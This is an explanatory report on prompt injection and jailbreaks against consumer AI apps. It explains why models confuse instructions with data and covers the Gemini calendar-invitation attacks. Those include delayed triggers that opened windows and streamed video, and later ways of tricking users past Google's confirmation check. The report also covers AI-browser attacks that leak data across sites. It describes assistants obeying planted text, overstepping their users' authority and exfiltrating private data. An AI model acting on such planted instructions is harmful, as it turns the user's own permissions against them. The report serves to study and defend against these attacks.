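# How hostile prompts and planted content in consumer AI apps harm users

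## How adversarial inputs reach a consumer AI app

Consumer AI apps are products such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, together with the companion apps, image generators and talking toys that companies build on the same technology. Most of them run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An AI assistant is an app that uses such a model to answer requests, and it may read the user's mail, files or web pages to do so. An agent is an assistant that also takes actions, such as clicking, sending or buying.

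All of these apps act on text, and some of it comes from people who want to harm the user or make the app break its own rules. For example, a stranger can leave a message where an assistant will read it, or a user can word a request so that an image generator makes a picture the company behind it has forbidden. Companies try to prevent harm with safeguards, which include model training, filters, confirmation requests, age checks and crisis messages. How hard this is depends a good deal on the unusual way a language model receives text.

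### One sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise this morning's email. The app assembles one long text for the model, starting with the developer's instructions (the "system prompt") and a description of the tools the model may call, such as one that searches mail and one that sends it. Her request comes next, followed by the contents of twelve messages. One of these, sent by a stranger, contains instructions for the assistant to find any password-reset emails, forward them to an outside address and delete the evidence. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), the software developer Simon Willison's running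 collection of posts on the subject, includes an early version of this message, which he wrote in 2023 for an imaginary mail assistant called Marvin.

The model may continue this text with a summary that mentions an odd request in the twelfth email, in which case the user loses nothing, or it may call the search tool. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes how such calls work. The model writes the name of a function and its parameters in a fixed format, and ordinary software around the model runs the function. That software receives a well-formed command but no record of which sentence in the text led to it. If the email is sent, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which a model obeys text that it should have treated only as material to read. Sending a user's private data, here the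 reset emails, to an attacker is called exfiltration.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the "role tags" that developers use to label each stretch of text as the developer's, the user's, the model's own or a tool's output. The developer's text takes priority over the user's, and the model should treat a fetched web page as information and never as instructions. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and the model follows this ranking only because it learned to in training.

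To find out how deep the habit goes, Ye and her or his co-authors would have to look inside the model, and they did.

Researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity while it processed identical web text under different tags, so that the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. In one model, text in the style of a user's request scored 99.7 percent as user text under the user tag, and still scored 87.6 percent when tagged as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time where the probe measured the least confusion about the text's source and 70 percent where it measured the most. This pattern doesn't prove that the confusion caused the leaks, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that reliably tracks where its text came from.

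The same thing can happen without an attacker. In 2024 a developer built a demonstration chatbot that looked up answers in the documentation for one of Willison's programs. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil. The search had retrieved a sample prompt from the documentation that included a gerbil, and the model followed it.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

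Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites that keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a site builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor types into a ready-made command, such as one that fetches the record of the user with that name. Instead of a name, a visitor can type a punctuation mark that closes the name early, followed by a command to delete the whole table. The database runs both commands. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the new attack after SQL injection because developers were building AI apps the same way, by joining their own words to other people's.

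Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as data even if it reads like a command. In 2022, Willison hoped language models could likewise have separate slots for instructions and data. An OpenAI model of the time already had two such slots, but text in the data slot could still take control of the model. In April 2023, he added a note to his post calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture then in use.

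A database engine treats commands and values as different kinds of input. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training and labelling add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because engineers who have learned to prevent it may assume they also know how to prevent prompt injection.

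A conventional model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "send" gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email. There is some evidence that planted instructions succeed partly because of this. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) applied a fixed rotation to the embeddings of all data tokens, so that instructions and data differ from the first step, and then fine-tuned several small open models. On one set of tests, planted instructions succeeded 4.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.7 percent in ordinary models. On another, the figures were 28.1 and 45.6 percent. The design also requires the app to know beforehand which text is data. An email program knows this, but a general chatbot often doesn't, because people paste all sorts of things into it.

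### The confused deputy

Obeying the wrong text does little harm when an app can only generate replies. Willison's example is a translation app that someone tricks into answering like a pirate. The mail assistant can do more harm because it acts with the user's permissions. Computer security has an old term for this problem, the "confused deputy", a program with legitimate powers that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf.

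The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a story about the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the file. Hardy could not trace the fault to any one line of code. The compiler, he wrote, "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate whose authority it was using for each task.

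His remedy was to give a program a file's name and the right to write to it as a single item, called a "capability", so that users could pass on only the rights they held themselves. An assistant that reads an inbox is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts with the user's authority while reading text written by strangers. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), an issue of Willison's newsletter, quotes a similar warning from Google's security engineers that a model may carry out "attacker commands using the user's authority".

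Tymshare's programmers could rewrite the compiler to keep its two authorities apart, but nobody can yet do that inside a language model. For this reason, David C calls the model "inherently confusable" and wants designers to limit what it can do. He cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and another developer that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the assistant could still summarise the twelve emails, but it could not forward anything, because the stranger who wrote the twelfth has no right to send mail from the account.

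### Who wrote it, how it arrived, whom it harms

Hostile email is only one way adversarial input reaches a consumer AI app. Villa and colleagues classify attacks partly by whether the adversary is the user, a third party who tampers with what the app reads, or someone who tampers with the model's training data. For attacks that don't involve training data, it also helps to ask how the text reached the model and who it harms.

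Third parties can get hostile text into an AI app in many ways. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) listed most of them early on. An attacker can put the text on a web page or in a social media post for a search to retrieve, send it by email, hide it in an image, or get users to copy and paste it themselves. The text can be invisible to people. The researchers found that a sidebar chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the open page, acted on instructions that a human visitor could not see.

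When third-party text contains instructions that harm the user, the input is a planted instruction, and the attack is prompt injection. A third party can also do harm without instructions, by publishing a false claim that an assistant then repeats as its answer. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent this, because the app already treats the page as data. Its mistake is trusting an unreliable source. Greshake and colleagues expected users to be easily misled through an assistant, because it writes in a confident tone and people assume that it is impartial.

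Other harmful text comes from the user. Some prompts harm other people, who may never have opened the app. Others harm the person typing, and the word "adversarial" fits these only loosely. A child asking a toy a question is not attacking anything, and neither is someone in distress, even when their message happens to get past a safeguard.

Eight documented cases fall into these four types as follows.

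| Type of input | Case | Who wrote the text | Route | Who is or could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Google's Gemini and calendar invitations | An outsider | Invitation in the user's calendar | The user |
| Planted instructions | AI browsers (web browsers with a built-in agent) | An outsider | Web page that the browser reads | The user |
| Planted instructions | "Summarize with AI" buttons | The party behind the button | Link that fills in a prompt when the user clicks | The user |
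| Planted instructions | Scam links and data theft through summaries | An outsider | Email or web page | The user |
| False content without instructions | AI search and shopping assistants | An outsider | Web page that a search retrieves | The user |
| User's prompt that harms others | Grok and undressed photographs | The user | Prompt with a photograph | The person in the photograph |
| User's prompt that harms the user | ChatGPT and Adam Raine | The user | Conversation | The user |
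| User's prompt that harms the user | Toys that contain chatbots | A child, or a tester in the child's place | Conversation with the toy | The child |

The buttons are the hardest to classify because their text reaches the assistant tagged as the user's, although someone else wrote it. A model that kept fetched pages strictly apart from users' requests would still accept it. The aim is to alter the facts and preferences that the assistant stores in memory, so a single click can affect later conversations.

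The types also tend to call for different remedies. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates security failures, which more often lead to technical countermeasures, from safety harms, where the response depends more on platform policy, cooperation between institutions and legislation. Delays in governance affect safety harms more. Planted instructions are mostly security failures, while the harms that users do to others or themselves are mostly safety harms.

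### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets an app to produce what its rules forbid. People often call this prompt injection too, but Willison objected to that in a March 2024 post. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the app has combined trusted text with untrusted text.

The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters when filtering attacks. A filter trained on known jailbreaks may catch a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story. It may well miss an emailed instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them, because the same request would be proper if it came from the user. Willison concedes that the two kinds of attack overlap a good deal, though. Many chat apps keep some of their safeguards in the system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt has carried out both.

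Others define jailbreaks and prompt injection differently. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt. Villa and colleagues treat the two as separate types of what they call instruction hijacking. They divide prompt injection into a direct form, where the user is the attacker, and an indirect form, where the user may be the victim. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two catalogues used by security staff, the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaks as prompt injection. From here on, prompt injection means only the indirect form, in which a third party plants the text, and a jailbreak always comes from the user.

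By that definition, the example that gave prompt injection its name was not prompt injection, because Riley Goodside supplied both the task and the text. On 11 September 2022 he showed that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, would abandon a translation into French if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. Willison proposed the name the next day. The phrase had already appeared on Twitter that May, and Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that the company had reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May.

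On 15 September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. The next day, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that his amusement was turning to concern because he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably prevent prompt injection.

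Jailbreaking spread among ordinary users shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Users got past its restrictions by describing an imaginary bot that had none, or by telling it to simulate a "developer mode". In both kinds of attack, researchers still assumed the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption in February 2023, when they introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" and demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. They named several possible targets, including personal assistants that read a user's email, have access to personal data and can send messages.

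## Calendar invitations that took control of Google's Gemini assistant

Gemini, Google's AI assistant, is available on the web, in a phone app and through Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant. It can read a user's Gmail, calendar and shared files, and on an Android phone it can also open other apps and operate household devices connected to Google Home. In August 2025 Nassi, Cohen and Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, which showed that an outsider could use many of these abilities against a user by sending a meeting invitation. The researchers came from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, and Android Authority covered their presentation at that month's Black Hat security conference.

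Prompt injection was nearly three years old by then, but many people still thought it was impractical outside the laboratory. The abstract of the researchers' talk, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attributes this to a belief that attackers would need machine learning expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and access to the model's internals. The researchers' own attack instead required the victim's email address.

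### From an invitation to an open window

One of the attacks opened a motorised window in the victim's apartment. The attacker put the whole attack in the title of a calendar invitation. The title began with text that imitated the markers a program might use to end a list of events and begin a set of instructions. The attacker then told Gemini that the user wanted it to operate Google Home, and that it should wait until the user typed "thanks" or a similar reply, then open the window. The title ended with another fake marker, to suggest that the user's own words came next.

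The invitation then has to get onto the victim's calendar. Google Calendar lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from senders they know, or only after they reply to the email. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people never change this setting. They also note that the stricter settings don't help much against a jealous spouse, a boss or a former friend, who is already a known sender.

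The victim may never see the invitation's strange title. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, the calendar displays only five events and hides the rest under "Show more". An attacker can send several harmless invitations along with the hostile one so that its title is hidden from the victim, but Gemini still reads it.

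Later, the victim asks Gemini about the week's meetings. Gemini fetches the events, including the one with the hostile title, and answers the question. It doesn't open the window until the victim says thanks.

### Why the order had to wait

Google had already made it difficult for the attack to open the window straight away. Gemini has a central model, the orchestrator, which plans the work and assigns parts of it to specialised components for Calendar, Gmail, Google Home and the phone's own functions. Only the orchestrator may start a component. Each component also returns only its output and does not share its working text, so a hostile title in the Calendar component could not call the Google Home component directly.

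The weak point is the Calendar component's output. A user who asks about meetings wants to hear their titles, so the component has to pass them on. The hostile title therefore reached the orchestrator inside a legitimate answer and stayed in the conversation. When the user said thanks, the orchestrator had a new message to respond to, and the conversation already contained the title's instructions for how to respond.

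*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains how a delayed order gets around a defence called "plan-then-execute". In this design, the system fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted material, so that material cannot add steps. A delayed order leaves the current plan unchanged and takes effect when the system makes the next one.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had published this technique earlier and used it to plant false memories in Gemini. Nassi and colleagues varied the trigger by attack. Any of a few polite replies would open the window, while any English word of more than two letters would delete calendar events.

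### What else an invitation could do

The study covers 14 scenarios in five classes, which differ mainly in how far the planted order reaches.

"Short-term context poisoning" affects a single conversation. In one demonstration, the victim asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, and it read out a fake medical diagnosis followed by a stream of abuse. In another, the victim thanked Gemini, and it replied by recommending a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter, with a link. "Long-term memory poisoning" would also affect later conversations, for example by storing an instruction to always promote a particular investment.

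In "tool misuse", the component that reads the hostile text also does the damage. When the researchers asked Gemini to read out the week's events, the Calendar component deleted one at random. In "automatic agent invocation", the component that reads the text triggers a different one, as in the attack on the window. The same method turned on a boiler and the lights.

"Automatic app invocation" makes Gemini open other apps on the phone, and works only on Android. A planted instruction made Gemini open a web address in the phone's browser, and the attacker's server could then estimate the phone's location from its IP address. When the instruction used a Zoom link instead, the phone opened Zoom, joined the attacker's meeting and began streaming video of the user. The attacker didn't have to obtain permission to use the camera because Zoom already had it.

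Stealing data this way took two invitations. The first made Gemini write a web address containing the titles of the day's meetings. The second made it open that address when the user said thanks, which sent six meeting titles to a server that logged the request. A hostile email subject line was used in the same way to steal the subject of another email in the victim's inbox.

Three of the 14 scenarios are extrapolations that the researchers did not run: a phishing attack, a lasting disinformation attack and a worm that spreads from inbox to inbox. They argued that phishing would work because the Kickstarter link had, that lasting disinformation would work because Rehberger had already done it, and that a worm would work because they could already steal emails.

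### How the researchers scored the risk

Each scenario received a grade for likelihood and another for impact. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The factors are the equipment, expertise, prior knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, the window of opportunity, and how much the user has to do. Impact is the highest grade among four kinds of harm (to safety, privacy, finances and the user's daily operations), each graded from negligible to critical. A matrix combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

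The attack that opens a window scores 3 on each of three factors because it needs only ordinary equipment, has an unlimited window of opportunity and takes less than a day to prepare. It scores 2 for the attacker's expertise, which is roughly that of someone with a bachelor's degree, and 2 for the user's part, because people routinely ask about their meetings. For the last factor, prior knowledge, the researchers count only the victim's email address. The average is at least 2.5, which makes the attack "very likely".

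The researchers graded the financial harm negligible and the operational harm minor, since the user can close the window. They graded the safety harm severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy harm critical because someone could photograph the user at home through the open window. Only the worst grade counts, so the impact is critical. The attack is also very likely, which makes the overall risk critical.

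| Scenario | Worst impact | Risk rating | Rating with proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video streaming, opening windows, stealing emails, worm | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing meeting titles | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive replies, boiler, lights, locating the user | Moderate | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Minor | Medium | Very low |
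| Disinformation | Negligible | Low | Very low |

Phishing ranks below the other critical harms because the victim has to type in a password or card number, which lowers its likelihood rating to "likely".

Nassi and colleagues report that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, though their own list gives ten out of 14, or 71 percent. "Likelihood" here measures how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone attempts it. Because 13 of the 14 scenarios get the same likelihood grade, the ranking depends almost entirely on impact, which the researchers graded using their own judgement. Several of those grades are debatable, including the one that makes a stranger switching on someone's lights a high risk. If the four scenarios with moderate impact were graded minor instead, the number rated high or critical would drop from ten to six.

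The home attacks also look somewhat harder to carry out than their score suggests. The planted order has to name the device, so the attacker must know or guess what the victim has installed. Most homes don't have motorized windows, though connected lights and heating are more common. The researchers considered the effects of tampering with a boiler easy to reverse but noted that someone who is away might not notice for hours or days.

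The experiments are less open to doubt. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and recorded the results on video, which shows that the attacks could work on real Google products, but not how often they would work or whether a stranger's settings would have stopped them. The experiments also used the models of early 2025, and Google has since changed both the models and their safeguards.

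### Google's fixes and the forecast

Google received the report on 22 February 2025 through its reward programme for AI vulnerabilities. In a reply printed with the study, the company called the scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks targeted its live products. It also credited the researchers with helping it to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack", and said it had moved planned work forward and assigned several teams to the problem.

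Google made three main changes. Gemini now asks for confirmation before many sensitive operations, including those that control devices or pass data between apps. Google improved its detection of suspicious web addresses, which Gemini removes from its answers. It also added a classifier, a separate model that looks for malicious instructions in the material Gemini reads. Google's staff then reran the original attacks, with many variations, and reported that the defences worked. According to Tom's Hardware, the protections took effect sometime between the February report and Google's June blog post about them, but it was unclear exactly when.

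The lower ratings in the table's last column do not come from testing these changes. They are the researchers' forecast for an assistant with five defences:

- Components keep their working text separate from one another.
- Fixed rules check what goes into and comes out of each component.
- The user confirms any action that follows from outside data.
- A single request can't set off a chain of tools.
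- The system works through a request with and without the outside data, and asks the user if the results differ.

The researchers estimated that an attacker facing all five defences would need serious expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. The scores for equipment and expertise therefore drop to 1, and those for knowledge and preparation time to 0. The window of opportunity stays at 3 and the user's part at 2. The six scores total 7 and average about 1.2, which counts as "unlikely". With that likelihood, no scenario rates above medium.

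### A way around the fixes

Yair soon tested Google's defences, and SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes the results. The old delayed trigger no longer worked, and Gemini refused every attempt to make it open a window when the user said "yes" or "thanks". But when a planted instruction made Gemini ask the user directly whether to open the window, and the user said yes, Gemini opened it.

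Yair inferred from this that a safeguard compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output to see whether the action made sense as a reply. An attacker therefore had to make Gemini ask for permission without the user noticing. Yair found two ways to do this, both aimed at people who talk to Gemini rather than type.

One method was to have Gemini ask about the window in Chinese, then ask in English whether that was all the user needed. A user who didn't understand Chinese would probably take the first question for a glitch and say yes to the second. The other method relied on Gemini not reading the text of clickable links aloud. Gemini displayed the question about the window as a link, while saying aloud that there had been an error and asking whether the user was still there. Someone driving would hear only the spoken part. Yair then combined the two methods by putting the Chinese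 question in a silent link.

This time the hostile text arrived in a phone notification. Gemini on Android can read out notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, so anyone who could message the victim could get text to the assistant. The planted text could make Gemini invent a message from one of the victim's contacts, even if the victim hadn't opened anything. The attacker didn't need to know any names, because the text instructed Gemini to take a real one from the other notifications.

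The new method reproduced most of the earlier outcomes, including control of home devices and the Zoom stream. It also made lasting changes to Gemini's memory and created a scheduled task that read the user's recent messages every evening. To get past a new check on web addresses, Yair's Zoom attack relied on an address that Google rated safe redirecting to Zoom. SafeBreach simulated this redirect for the demonstration by changing a setting on the test phone, and its real website never sent anyone to Zoom.

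SafeBreach reported all this to Google on 17 August 2025, less than six months after the original report. That casts doubt on the forecast, although it doesn't directly test the scores from Nassi and colleagues, because Google's defences didn't include everything they had proposed. Yair found the gap by trial and error, using ordinary messages and an insight into how people respond to a voice. The estimate of months of work and a cluster of processors assumed that an attacker would have to beat the defences technically, but fooling the user was enough.

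The case also exposes a weakness in asking users for confirmation. A confirmation protects users only if the question they see or hear is the same one the system takes them to be answering. Gemini wrote the question here, and the attacker was telling Gemini what to write. A fixed confirmation screen that the model could not reword or hide would have been harder to fake.

On 14 November 2025, Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside research.

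### Invitations since the fixes

In January 2026 other researchers, at the security company Miggo, disclosed a calendar attack that hid its instruction in an event's description instead of its title. According to Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026), the instruction took effect only when the user asked Gemini to summarise the day's meetings. Gemini then created a new calendar event and copied the details of the user's meetings into it, including participants and notes. That event leaked the summaries to the attacker, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

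This attack took place entirely within the calendar, without Google Home, a browser or a suspicious web address. It relied on reading and creating events, which a calendar assistant is supposed to do, so safeguards that look for one component triggering another have little to detect. Google had dealt with the flaw by the time SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) appeared on 19 January.

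A month earlier, Noma Security had published GeminiJack, an attack on the version of Gemini that Google sells to companies. Brodt and colleagues list it as a "zero-click" attack, in which sharing a document or calendar invitation with the victim was enough to start the theft of company data.

Zorz (2026), in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar*, reported in October that email security companies were seeing a sharp escalation in malicious calendar invitations. The title refers to an invitation that remains on the calendar after a filter has quarantined the email. These are ordinary attacks aimed at people, and nothing in the report shows that they contain instructions for an AI assistant. But criminals already use the delivery route that Nassi and colleagues relied on, and someone who sends such invitations in bulk could add a planted instruction with almost no extra effort.

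### The promptware kill chain

Nassi and colleagues call hostile prompts of this kind "promptware", by analogy with malware. Brodt and colleagues, who include Nassi, took the analogy further in 2026. Security analysts often break an intrusion into a series of stages, called a kill chain, because defenders can stop it at any one of them. The promptware version has seven:

1. Initial access, in which the hostile text gets into the model's context.
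2. Privilege escalation, in which it overcomes the model's refusals or other limits.
3. Reconnaissance, in which it gets the model to find out what data and tools are available.
4. Persistence, in which it survives beyond a single exchange.
5. Command and control, in which the attacker sends new orders while the attack is under way.
6. Lateral movement, in which it spreads to other programs, devices or people.
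7. Actions on objective, meaning the harm the attacker wanted.

The invitation attack covers five of these. The invitation provides access, and Brodt and colleagues count the delayed trigger as privilege escalation. The attack persists because the title stays on the calendar, where Gemini can read it again. It moves laterally from Calendar to Google Home or Zoom, and it ends with an open window or a video stream. The attack has no reconnaissance because the attacker decides everything in advance, and no command and control because the attacker can't change the instructions once Gemini has read them.

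Some later attacks removed that last restriction. In Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Copilot kept fetching new instructions from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the goal partway through. ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT from the same month, saved itself in the assistant's memory, so it no longer depended on the user asking about a particular email or meeting. It could also copy itself to other people. Both attacks also cover five stages, but not the same five.

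Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and concluded that attacks have grown steadily more elaborate. None of the three from 2023 had at least four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 (58 percent) and 15 of the 21 since (71 percent). But most of that increase came between 2023 and 2024, and no attack has gone beyond the five stages that an email worm called Morris II reached in March 2024. The sample consists of attacks they considered prominent, mostly demonstrations by security researchers, so it is a better record of what people have shown to be possible than of what criminals do.

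The number of stages is also a poor measure of an attack's harm. An event title in a calendar counts as persistence, just as an implant in the assistant's memory does, but the user can remove the title by deleting the event. An attack with few stages can still be costly. In November 2024, someone used a three-stage attack to talk Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, into handing over $47,000 of real money.

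## Web pages that give orders to AI browsers

The researchers who attacked Gemini through a calendar invitation needed the victim's email address. An attacker who uses a web page doesn't need the address, as long as the victim asks an agent to read the page. The agent in an AI browser can read pages and, in some products, act on them by clicking, typing and opening tabs. OpenAI released a browser called ChatGPT Atlas and the search company Perplexity released one called Comet, while Google and Microsoft added assistants to Chrome and Edge. The agent generally works in the browser where the user is already logged in to email, shops and a bank.

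### The same-origin policy

Suppose a man has his bank's website open in one tab and a hostile page in another. Both pages run scripts, small programs that the browser downloads with the page. Without restrictions, a script on the hostile page could read his balance or submit a transfer form. Browsers prevent this with the same-origin policy, which lets a script read data only from its own origin.

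An origin consists of a scheme (http or https), a host name (the site's address) and a port number, which identifies a channel on the server. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. Pages in different folders of the bank's site have the same origin, but the http and https versions of the same page do not.

The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many sites do to show advertisements. If the hostile page displays the bank's page in a frame, the man sees both, but neither page's scripts can read the other page.

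The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy his account number from his bank's page and paste it into a hostile one, because the policy treats that as his own decision. An AI agent can do the same on his behalf. It reads the bank's page, keeps the contents in its history, and moves on to the hostile page. If that page contains an instruction to type the account number into a form and the agent obeys, the browser doesn't block it, because no script has read anything from another origin.

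### What seven products could reach

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), of the University of Washington, tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. One test page said that a woman called Alice likes cats, and contained a frame from another site saying that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the frame.

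The researchers used other pages to test whether an agent would read background tabs, read passwords or type into a form. They recorded an ability if they saw it once, and repeated failed attempts at least three times in new chats. A "no" in their results could therefore mean either that the agent couldn't do something or that the model refused.

| Product | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page for the user | Followed the test page's instructions |
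|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode would read a password even when the screen showed it as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run new code inside any page. Unlike the others, it is a browser extension, an add-on that the user installs, and Anthropic gave it permission to access every site.

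The assistants in the last three rows had access to much less information. When the user clicked a button to summarise a page, Firefox passed on the outer page's text but left out any frames. Copilot did not seem to detect frames, but it was the only assistant that read several tabs from different sites without asking for permission.

The final column reports a fairly mild test. The page contained instructions to enter two words into two boxes, and the user had told the agent to take any actions the page specified. Atlas complied, which hardly counts as hijacking because the user had asked for it. The other three agents that could type refused despite the user's request.

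### The attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner then combined these abilities into an attack with six steps:

1. The user visits the attacker's page.
2. That page loads a page from another site in a frame.
3. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
4. The agent reads both pages, along with a planted instruction to include the framed page in the summary and put the result in a form.
5. The agent types the summary into the form on the attacker's page.
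6. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the text.

This attack worked on Atlas in Agent Mode, using the researchers' own test pages and a simplified planted instruction. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they established only that the agents could read another site's frame and type into a page, which the attack requires. They had no working prompt injection for these agents and stole nothing. They hadn't tried very hard to write one, because they were studying what would happen if someone else did.

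The bank is a poor target for this version of the attack, which works only if the bank's page allows other sites to frame it and the browser sends the user's login cookies to the framed page. Sites that hold secrets generally block one or the other. The reverse attack seems more dangerous. A hostile advertisement in a frame can steal information from the page around it, which the user has opened and logged in to in the normal way. The researchers demonstrated this on Atlas too. It requires a site that shows private information next to somebody else's content, such as a webmail service with advertisements.

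An attacker could also use an agent's access to change things on another site. In a demonstration with Claude for Chrome, instructions in a frame led Claude to alter the surrounding page, which came from a different site, but only after the user had confirmed. In a third attack, which needs no planted instructions, a fake bank page gives a false telephone number, and an agent that keeps a history of past chats may repeat the number weeks later with no sign that it came from a fake page. Comet mixed its sources in this way near the end of the tests, when it listed seven animals that Alice liked, collected from earlier pages and conversations.

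The companies had more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that Roesner and Kohlbrenner call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied by the time of writing.

OpenAI's objection was reasonable in February, but later evidence has weakened it. In August 2026 the security company Zenity Labs showed at the Black Hat conference that it could hijack the agents in Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Edge. According to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*, the attacks could steal information and take over accounts. Notebookcheck reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and that Zenity had already demonstrated the flaw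 on Comet in March. This doesn't prove that the six steps would work on all five products, but on three of them the model's refusal was the only barrier, and Zenity got past it.

### How often agents carry data across

In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, published in June, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a set of tests called SOPBench to measure how often an instruction planted on one site makes an AI browser agent leak private information from another. In each run, the agent first does a job on a page that contains private information, such as an insurance claim or a list of recent orders. The user then asks it to do something ordinary on a page from another site, such as replying to a Reddit post, where a planted instruction tells it to include the private information. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data that the attacker wanted.

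The researchers paired ten kinds of private page with five kinds of public one. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet lets users choose the underlying model, and it leaked the data in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had to operate both browsers by hand, so they ran each pairing only three times, and the totals are more reliable than the result for any one pairing.

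Comet refused the University of Washington's instructions, but Wang and colleagues found leak rates above 60 percent. The wording probably explains most of the difference. Roesner and Kohlbrenner labelled their text as instructions for an agent, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote theirs to look like a natural part of the page, such as a note on how to handle an issue on the programming site GitHub.

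The leak rate also varied with the kind of page. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker wrote the whole form, and in 12 of 30 on GitHub pages. Forms normally ask for personal details, so a request for them doesn't look out of place there.

BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, could run automatically, so the researchers tested it 100 times per pairing. With GPT-5.4 and handwritten planted instructions, its leak rate ranged from 3 percent for personnel records paired with Reddit to 100 percent for nearly every kind of private page paired with a form. When the researchers had a second model rewrite the planted text repeatedly, keeping the versions that worked best, the 3 percent rate rose to 49 percent. A low leak rate against one fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that a browser is safe.

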